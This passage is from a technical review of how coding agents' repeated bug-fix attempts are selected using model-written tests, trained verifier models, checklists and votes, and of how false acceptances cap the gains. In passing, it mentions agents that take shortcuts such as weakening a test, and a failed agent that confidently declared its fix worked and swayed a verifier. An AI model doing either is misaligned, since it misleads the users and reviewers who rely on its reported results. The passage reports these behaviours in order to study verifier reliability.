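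*Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, tested an open-weight model in the same system. In a small experiment, it reran the patch and test stages with DeepSeek-V3 on 100 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified. With patches selected only by the scripts they passed, Claude resolved 45.74% and DeepSeek-V3 about 39.7%, a difference of 6.02 points. DeepSeek-V3 achieved 87% of Claude's score through a service that charged less than a tenth of the price.

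These figures are not comparable with the 57.4%, because they cover fewer issues and leave out the final selection stage. DeepSeek-V3 also used context from the main experiment, in which Claude had ranked the relevant files, so this was not a fully open system. Brown found that DeepSeek-V3's coverage was still rising at the experiment's largest budget. More attempts from the cheaper model might therefore close the gap, if the tests can identify the extra correct patches.

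### How a vote picks the wrong patch

Tests written by a model can pass every patch, reject correct patches, or be based on the same misunderstanding as the patches they are meant to check. A small invented example shows all three problems.

A function calculates how many pages a list fills at five items per page. Its formula is n // 5 + 1, where // divides and drops the remainder. A user reports that ten items give three pages instead of two. The correct fix is to round up, so that 11 items still fill three pages. But in some attempts, the model misreads the report to mean that only full pages count.

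The model writes three tests, which require 2 pages for 10 items, 4 pages for 20 items and, wrongly, 2 pages for 11 items. The original code returns 3, 5 and 3, so it fails all three tests, and each test appears to reproduce the bug. The repository has no tests of its own for this function.

| Patch | New formula | 10 items (test requires 2) | 20 items (test requires 4) | 11 items (test requires 2) | Tests passed |
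|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | n / 5, rounded up | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B (correct) | (n − 1) // 5 + 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C (wrong) | n // 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D (wrong) | n // 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| E (wrong) | n / 5, rounded to the nearest whole number | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Patches C, D and E pass every test, and a vote among them selects the wrong formula, which C and D share. Agentless Mini's scoring rule also picks the wrong group, which scores 3 × 3² = 27, over the correct group, which scores 2 × 2² = 8. CodeMonkeys' final stage could not select a correct patch either, because all three patches that reach it are wrong.

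Without the faulty test, all five patches would pass the two remaining tests, and the vote would still favour C and D, which are identical, over A and B, which are correct but written differently.

A test that requires three pages for 11 items would separate the correct patches from the wrong ones. But the original code already passes that test, so a filter like the one in Agentless, which keeps only tests that fail on the original code, would discard it. Reproduction tests of this kind cannot catch patches that break working behaviour. That requires regression tests, and the repository here has none.

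### How reliable model-written tests are

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors using 82,579 patches that various coding agents had written for 619 issues in ten programming languages. The average issue has about 45 correct patches, meaning ones that pass the official tests, and 89 wrong ones. Coding agents then wrote a set of tests for each issue, and Lu and colleagues ran each set on all the patches for that issue.

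| Model that wrote the tests | Reproduces the bug and accepts the developers' fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 (open-weight) | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3 and two DeepSeek-V4 models (open-weight) | 30–39% | 81–85% | 45–54% | 3.7–4.5% |

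The last column gives the share of issues for which the tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. Selection requires less, because a user only needs one correct patch to rank first. Lu and colleagues also removed issues whose bugs the test writers consistently reproduced, so ordinary bugs should be somewhat easier.

The figures for correct patches are more worrying for someone with an open-weight model, because Kimi-K3's tests accept only 41% of them. On 49% of issues, its tests reject every wrong patch, the highest figure among the models in the table, but tests that reject nearly everything would also do well on that measure. If only one or two of a user's attempts are correct, Kimi-K3's tests could easily reject every correct one.

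A case from Caddy, a web server, shows how a plausible test can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. Caddy failed to start when a user listed several addresses in the `default_bind` setting. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual standard for a good reproduction test. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a wrong patch that the official tests reject. It also checked for an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a correct patch. Across all the patches for this issue, the test rejected 66% of the wrong ones and accepted 49% of the correct ones.

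The issue doesn't mention address order either, so a careful human could have written the same test. Some of the errors Lu and colleagues count are therefore disagreements about behaviour the bug report didn't specify. A user who knows what the software should do can settle these by reading the test, but running more tests won't help.

Current work tries to improve the tests themselves. In *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, a testing agent can revise a reproduction test when exchanges with the patch-writing agent suggest that the test is wrong. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) develops tests and fixes together, making the tests stricter over several rounds. It evaluates both the tests and the fixes on 433 SWE-bench Verified issues that have a developer-written fix and a suitable developer-written test.

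Lu and colleagues instead trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write better tests, using examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open-weight model. The researchers selected examples whose tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones well, rather than those whose tests only reproduced the bug and accepted the developers' fix. Training on a larger set of these examples roughly tripled the share of issues on which the model's tests made no errors, compared with training on repair attempts alone. It also made the model better at repairing software.

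## Choosing among attempts with a trained verifier model

Another way to choose among attempts is to train a language model to recognise successful ones. This verifier model reads the record of each attempt and scores it, and the user submits the attempt with the highest score. The model runs no code, so it can also judge patches for software that is hard to install or has few tests. Cobbe and colleagues trained such verifiers for school mathematics, where a solution is a few lines long. A coding agent's record can be much longer, with dozens of commands and their output before a short patch.

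### Training on labelled attempts

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym partly to produce labelled attempts for training a verifier. It contains 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. An agent can attempt each task repeatedly, and the task's working tests label every attempt automatically.

"Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym" fine-tunes a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to read an attempt and answer YES if it succeeded and NO if it failed. The training data contains 1,318 successful attempts and the same number of failed ones. Of the successful attempts, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 came from the paper's own agent, another fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

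A plain YES or NO would leave many attempts tied, so the score uses the probabilities behind the answer:

score = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)),

where l_y and l_n are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to YES and NO as its next token. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The division removes the remaining 0.2, which the model has spread over irrelevant tokens.

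On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier raised the share of solved issues by about half with 16 attempts:

| Attempts | Best@k | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| 16 | 32.0% | 42.8% |

When at least one of eight attempts produced a correct patch, the verifier chose a correct one 79% of the time. With 16 attempts, this fell to 75%. Going from eight to 16 attempts raised coverage by 5.0 points but best@k by only 2.2 points.

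The source of the training examples had a large effect. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at about 22%, barely above the score of a single attempt. Training only on the agent's own attempts worked somewhat better, and training on a mixture of the two reached about 27% with eight attempts. In these comparisons, training updated all of the verifier's parameters. The 29.8% in the table came from LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Pan and colleagues suspect that LoRA did better because it limits overfitting, a risk with so few examples.

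Extra attempts also stop helping sooner with a small verifier. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Lite with the Moatless Tools scaffold, a 7-billion-parameter verifier raised the score of an agent of the same size from 10% to 13.3% with eight attempts. A 32-billion-parameter verifier raised a 32-billion-parameter agent from 19.7% to 26.3%. With the smaller verifier, scores stopped improving after four attempts, even when it ranked the larger agent's work, while with the larger one they were still improving at eight.

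### Combining a verifier model with tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared a trained verifier directly with model-written tests. The agent, a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fine-tuned on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. With 26 attempts per issue, coverage rose to 64.4%.

They then selected among the 26 attempts in two ways. The first used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer YES or NO, as in SWE-Gym. The second used the repository's regression tests and new tests from a testing agent. This agent was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to explore the repository and write a script of ten tests. Best@26 was 42.8% with the verifier model and 43.7% with the tests. Both methods stopped improving well before the 26th attempt.

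The two methods scored nearly the same but made different mistakes. The main problem with the generated tests was that, for most issues, fewer than 20% of them distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed on the original, faulty code or failed on the developers' own fix. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were harmful because they accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones.

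The verifier model rarely produces ties, but its score can depend on how an attempt reads. Jain and colleagues retrained it with parts of the record removed:

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy on single attempts | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and record without the agent's written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues also examined which passages received the most attention in the verifier model. The verifier judged one failed attempt at an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, to be correct. The passages that received the most attention were those where the agent declared that its fix worked and listed what it had accomplished. They conclude that verifiers may rely on an agent's confident tone instead of checking the patch.

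The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered best@26 by only 1.4 points, while removing the rest of the record lowered it by another 3.8. The rest is mostly commands and their output, which can include results from tests the agent ran, and those results are good evidence for a verifier to use. Attention is also only a rough guide to what caused a model's answer, so the SymPy case shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

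The combined method uses tests to make the main decision and the verifier model to exclude bad candidates and break ties. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the *n* attempts with the highest model scores.
2. Run the regression tests on these, and set the test score to zero for any patch that does worse than the best of them.
3. For the others, add the number of generated tests passed to the model's score, and submit the patch with the highest total.

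The model's score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot outweigh a difference of one test. An invented example with *n* = 3 shows how this can correct both kinds of mistake. All four patches in the example pass the regression tests.

| Patch | Model score | Generated tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.80 | 7 | 7.80 |
| B (wrong) | 0.60 | 7 | 7.60 |
| C (wrong, with a confident explanation) | 0.90 | 4 | 4.90 |
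| D (wrong, but accepted by a faulty test) | 0.10 | 8 | Excluded |

Selecting by the verifier model's score alone would pick C, and selecting by test results alone would pick D. The combined rule excludes D for its low model score, ranks C low because it fails most tests, and chooses A over B because A has the higher model score.

With 26 attempts, the combined rule solved 51.0% of issues, over seven points more than either method alone. Much of the improvement came from the repositories' existing regression tests, which raised the model's score from about 43% to 47.4% when added alone. The generated tests supplied the rest. Replacing the testing agent's tests with tests from Agentless lowered the combined score to 48.8%, and skipping the first step lowered it to 49.8%.

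Extra tests were sometimes a better use of computing time than extra repair attempts. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. A run of the testing agent also usually takes much less computing time than a repair attempt.

The same rule also worked with a stronger agent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the company and the Agentica team trained Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, averaged over 16 runs. The combined selection raised this to 57.9% with eight attempts and 59.0% with 16, while coverage at 16 was 71.0%. Because the last eight attempts added only about one point, Together AI advises that eight are enough for most practical purposes. *DeepSWE* also lists Skywork-SWE,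 another open 32-billion-parameter agent, which went from 38.0% to 47.0% with eight attempts and a verifier model alone.

### When the agent outgrows the verifier

A verifier that works for one agent may fail for a better one. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested several older verifiers and its own on 32 attempts per issue from three agents. Its own verifier, also called SWE-RM, is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token.

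| Selection method | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier model | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE verifier model | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The single-attempt score for OpenHands-LM-32B comes from Together AI. All four older methods improved on it by at least four points. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four solved fewer issues by choosing among 32 attempts than the model solved with a single attempt.

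SWE-RM leads partly because it was trained on attempts by Qwen3-Coder agents, as well as by Claude, and then tested on two Qwen3-Coder agents, Flash and Max. Some of its developers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, which also develops those agents. SWE-RM's lead over the next best method is 7.4 points on Flash and 7.0 on Max, but only 4.2 on OpenHands-LM-32B. The comparison tests DeepSWE's two methods only separately, although DeepSWE got its best result by combining them.

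The older verifiers probably failed largely because the records of the attempts were too long for them. The SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers can read about 32,000 tokens, and newer agents often produce far more. When Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and best@32 was 67.4%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it could score 88.3% of the attempts, and best@32 was 70.6%. With a limit of 256,000, it could score all of them, and best@32 was 74.4%.

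The amount of training data also matters. With fewer than about 5,000 labelled attempts, the verifier's choices could get worse as the number of candidates grew. With more than 20,000, they generally improved as candidates were added, though going from 25,000 to 100,000 brought little gain in best@k. Shum and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained on little data is more likely to give an unfamiliar wrong attempt a very high score, and that larger batches contain more unfamiliar attempts. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on only 2,636 examples.

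The source of the examples mattered much less than in SWE-Gym. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, best@32 was 58.6% after training on the agent's own attempts, 58.2% after training on Claude's, and 59.6% with a mixture. For Max, the mixture was slightly worse than either source alone. Larger training sets may make a verifier less sensitive to which model produced the examples, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

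### How to measure a verifier

A common measure of a verifier is AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM had nearly equal AUCs, 0.776 and 0.783, but their best@32 scores were 51.2% and 62.0%.

One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over attempts from all issues together. A verifier can get a high AUC this way by scoring attempts at easy issues higher, since most of them succeed. But this does not help the user choose among attempts at the same issue.

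A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. Ranking attempts does not require calibration, because only the order of the scores affects the choice. Calibration matters to a user who wants to stop at the first attempt above a threshold, or to reject all attempts if none is good enough. On Flash, SWE-RM's scores differed from the actual success rates by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for the SWE-Gym verifier. More training data continued to improve calibration after best@k had nearly stopped rising.

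A verifier that ranks attempts well is not necessarily good enough to train an agent. Shum and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with rewards from each of two verifiers that had improved selection almost equally. Training improved steadily with the first but collapsed with the second, which had lower AUC and poorer calibration. When the rewards combined SWE-RM's scores with ordinary test results, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when rewards came from tests alone.

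### Checklists written for each issue

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single YES or NO with a checklist. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a list of requirements for a good patch, each weighted from 1 to 3. The requirements cover the scope of the edit, the behaviour described in the issue, the expected behaviour when the code runs, and shortcuts such as weakening a test. An item might require the patch to modify a particular class in a particular file.

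GPT-5 then checks each patch against every item without running the code. The score is the total weight of satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. If a patch satisfies items with weights 3, 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2, it scores 7/9, or 0.78. Because of the findings in R2E-Gym, GPT-5 receives only the patch, not the agent's commands or thoughts.

With 16 attempts per issue, the method produced the best results in the comparison for both open agents:

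| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judges each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist by Claude, applied by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle verifier (coverage) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

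The simplest method in the table, choosing the patch whose text is most similar to the other 15, gained 8 to 11 points over a random choice. It requires no verifier model or tests.

These results depend on closed models, which someone relying on local inference would not use. When open models wrote the checklists for Qwen3-Coder-30B's patches, the score fell to about 45% with checklists from Qwen3-Coder-30B itself and about 43% with those from Qwen3-32B. Both are below the 47.6% from simple similarity, and GPT-5 still did the checking. Training can narrow this difference. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Claude's checklist-writing runs, and its checklists then selected better patches than the same model did when fine-tuned as a YES-or-NO classifier.

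Checklists may also catch faults that the benchmark's hidden tests miss. GPT-5 reviewed patches from a sample of 100 issues that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It judged 54% of the failed checklist items to be substantive, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were mostly redundant, too specific or inconsistent with the issue. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 both applied the checklists and judged the failed items.

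### The results side by side

All results below are for SWE-bench Verified. Where coverage is known, the last column gives the share of the gap between one attempt and full coverage that selection closed.

| Open model | Pass@1 | Best@k | Coverage | k | Verifier | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 16 | Trained model, Pan and colleagues | 51% |
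| R2E-Gym-32B | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 26 | Trained model and tests, Jain and colleagues | 55% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | 38.0% | 47.0% | – | 8 | Trained model, listed by Together AI | – |
| DeepSWE-32B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 16 | Trained model and tests, Together AI | 58% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% | – | 32 | Trained model, Shum and colleagues | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | 32 | Trained model, Shum and colleagues | – |
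| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 16 | Checklist by closed models, Raghavendra and colleagues | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 16 | Checklist by closed models, Raghavendra and colleagues | 56% |

Every verifier with a known coverage recovered between half and two thirds of the difference, about as much as CodeMonkeys did with tests and a closed model, or somewhat more. The agents varied more, solving between 21% and 42% of the issues in one attempt. The scaffolds and numbers of attempts differ between rows, so the rows do not rank the verifiers. Some pass@1 figures come from a single run at temperature 0, while those for DeepSWE and the two checklist rows are averages over 16 attempts.

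The table leaves out two of the highest recent scores for open agents, both with eight attempts: 68.2% for the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B agent trained in *SWE-World* and 70.8% for SWE-Master-32B. The verifier in *SWE-World* predicts the results of a test run, and its inputs include the benchmark's own unit tests and the developers' fix, neither of which a user with a new bug has. *SWE-Master* uses the same kind of verifier, so the same caution applies to its score. It runs three simulated evaluations of each attempt and breaks ties at random. Even with these inputs, the verifier was right about only 77.6% of attempts in *SWE-Master*, because it predicts test results instead of running the tests.

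### Do current open models still benefit?

A trained verifier can still improve the results of strong open agents, but the verifier must improve as the agents do. The best evidence is the increase from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, whose single-attempt score is more than three times that of the SWE-Gym agent. Older verifiers' results on the same attempts show that not every verifier produces this gain. None of these experiments used newer open-weight models such as Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4, so the gain for those models is unknown.

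The newest trained verifier also has difficulty recognising failed attempts. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write an analysis of an attempt before giving its verdict. GPT-5.5 first compared pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained why one had succeeded and the other had failed. Hu and Chong trained the Qwen model on about 10,000 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 further attempts, rewarding the model whenever its verdict agreed with the tests. All the attempts came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model.

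On 43,445 attempts at issues it had not seen in training, the verifier's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the explanations and 78% after the practice. Two thirds of these attempts were successful, so answering YES every time would also have scored 66%, 12 points below the final model. On attempts at R2E-Gym tasks, however, the final model's accuracy was 62%, while answering YES every time would have scored 68%.

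The final model recognised 85% of the successful attempts but only 64% of the failed ones, a false acceptance rate of 36%. The original Qwen model had accepted or left unclassified nearly every failed attempt. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are harder to learn because they are more varied and their signs are often subtle. They tested verdicts on single attempts, not selection among several, so their results cannot be added to the table of best@k scores.

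Verifiers trained on benchmarks may also transfer badly to everyday programming. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested them on records of real users' sessions, using two measures of success: whether the project merged the proposed change, and whether the code survived afterwards. Verifiers trained only on benchmark data had an AUC of about 0.45 to 0.48, no better than guessing. Training on real sessions raised the AUC to 0.58 with merging as the training signal and to 0.69 with code survival.

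Both signals are imperfect, since a team may reject a correct patch or keep a wrong one. They are also rare, with survival data for about 4% of the recorded work and merge data for about 6%. OpenHands therefore labelled all the recorded work with 24 observable features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request or gone beyond it, and trained the verifier to predict these as well.

OpenHands also tested this verifier on SWE-bench Verified, using only issues on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. With eight attempts, the verifier chose a correct patch for 73.8% of these issues, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The gain across the whole benchmark would be smaller, because on the remaining issues any choice gives the same result. An earlier verifier, described in All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*,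 had ranked attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model.

A user can also use the same scores to decide when to stop sampling. Accepting the first attempt that scored above a threshold gave a success rate on these issues 17.7 points higher than choosing at random, after an average of 1.35 attempts. This gain was slightly larger than the gain from ranking all eight attempts, and it took about a sixth as many attempts.

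## How verifier errors limit the gain from more attempts

If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts, extra attempts cannot raise its user's success rate above a certain limit. Each new attempt may produce a correct patch, but it may also produce a wrong one that passes the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the limit for a single task where the user makes N attempts and submits one at random from those that the verifier accepts. The limit depends on the chance p that an attempt is correct, the share t of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the share f of wrong attempts that it accepts.

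An attempt is correct and also passes the verifier with probability a = t·p. It passes, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, and then the user has nothing to submit. Otherwise, the submitted attempt is correct with probability a/s. The overall chance of success is therefore

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

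Suppose an agent repairs a bug correctly in 10% of attempts, and the user's tests accept 90% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. The tests then accept a correct patch in 9% of attempts (a = 0.09) and a wrong one in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9), so they accept 13.5% of attempts overall (s = 0.135). The ceiling on the agent's success rate is therefore a / s = 0.09 / 0.135, or 67%.

| Attempts | Coverage | User submits a correct patch | User submits a wrong patch | Tests reject everything |
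|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 31% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |

With 50 attempts, the agent almost certainly writes at least one correct patch, but the user still submits a wrong one a third of the time.

False acceptances lower the ceiling much more than false rejections do. Tests that accepted every correct patch would raise the ceiling only from 67% to 69%, because further attempts make up for most wrongly rejected patches. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 91%. The ceiling is 100% when there are no false acceptances, which is nearly the case for exploitation tasks with a flag to capture.

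The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the task. The ratio of correct to wrong attempts among those accepted is

(p / (1 − p)) · (t / f),

which is 1/9 × 18 = 2 in the example. If the agent succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the same tests give a ceiling of 15%. If it succeeds in half of them, the ceiling is 95%.

This has a large effect on a benchmark of mixed difficulty. Take the hypothetical benchmark from earlier, with 20 tasks at a 50% chance of success per attempt, 30 at 5% and 50 at 0.1%, and apply the same tests to all of them:

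| Attempts | Coverage | Tasks solved with these tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 28% |
| 100 | 55% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 34% |

With few attempts, the verifier is nearly as good as one that never accepts a wrong patch. Iyengar proves that the loss from false acceptances is at most N·f, so it is small when N and f are both small. Results from the first few attempts are therefore misleading. In simulations with a 10% average false acceptance rate, a power law fitted to 32 attempts per problem predicted continued growth. Its forecasts for up to 8,192 attempts differed from the true success rates by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for forecasts from the formula.

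The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. But repair agents often write near-identical patches, and if one wrong patch passes the tests, its near-copies usually will too. The formula also assumes that the user picks at random among accepted attempts. If the user instead submits the attempt with the highest score, the ceiling is the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. That can be above or below a/s, depending on whether the verifier is most reliable at its highest scores.

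### Weak models with imperfect tests

A weak model with an imperfect verifier may never match a strong model, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as ground truth, so a false acceptance was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Most models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

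The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate.

In one HumanEval problem, the task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small open-weight model, generated a version that also converts each number to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so the program passes, but it fails the extended tests, which include decimals. Most of the difference between models came from problems with similarly weak original tests.

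Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct submission a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the verifier. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

This may seem odd, since the tenth attempt at a problem is no more likely to be wrong than the first. But a user only makes a tenth attempt if the tests have rejected the first nine, and that mostly happens on hard problems. A simple model in the paper shows the effect with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows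 from those values:

| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy, if the tests rejected all earlier attempts | Chance that this attempt is correct and passes | Chance that it is wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best, because a third is more likely to harm than help. If a wrong submission does twice as much harm, one attempt is best.

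The low optimum depends on that penalty, because without one, extra attempts never reduce the expected number of correct submissions. The optimum also varied between models for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. For the Code Llama models, wrong acceptances grew slowly with the number of attempts, and when the penalty was low, the optimum was much higher.

These experiments used short functions and human-written tests. A user with a new bug would often rely on model-written tests, which also reject some correct patches. Stroebl and colleagues expect that this could widen the gap between weak and strong models, but did not test it.

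### Strong models and fixed tests

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but tests miss a larger share of them. Using data from Stroebl and colleagues, Iyengar measured the false acceptance rate of the original HumanEval tests for 17 models. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between false acceptance rate and model ability was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP.

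Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the main finding in that earlier paper concerns a different quantity. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which rises. Both can be true, as an invented example with 1,000 attempts per model shows:

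| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 14 (1.5%) | 47 (31%) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The strong model is still the better choice. But a forecast that combined its success rate with the false acceptance rate measured on the weak model's outputs would be too optimistic, so a user who switches to a stronger model needs to measure the verifier's false acceptance rate again.

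For verifiers that give a score, adjusting the acceptance threshold can remove this effect. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on mathematics answers from two Llama models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model more often than from the 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Ordinary tests only pass or fail a program, so they have no threshold to adjust.

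### Votes and panels of judges

Majority voting levels off even sooner than selection by tests. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH benchmark problems: taking the most common answer, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and weighting the votes by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

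As with Agentless, a vote cannot pick out rare correct answers, but a good verifier might still recognise them. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer on easier, school-level problems. They found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of the solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong.

Asking several language models to judge each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight such judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. For a third of these answers, at least six judges accepted the answer as correct. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The second increase is proportionally larger, so on these pooled figures the extra verdicts slightly lower the maximum success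 rate that more attempts can reach. In practice, the success rate changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Using nine verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised it for correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, this added 4.8 points to the success rate, enough to justify using the panel, which had been useless on the other benchmark.

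### Filtering the patches of a repair agent

With only one attempt, a verifier can make a repair agent's results worse. Iyengar used 22 recorded attempts by the R2E-Gym agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, along with scores from that project's verifier model. Submitting a single attempt without a filter solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting it only if it scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

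A user may still want the filter because it also removes many wrong patches, which the measure does not count. If the aim is to solve as many issues as possible, the best threshold depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar's method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

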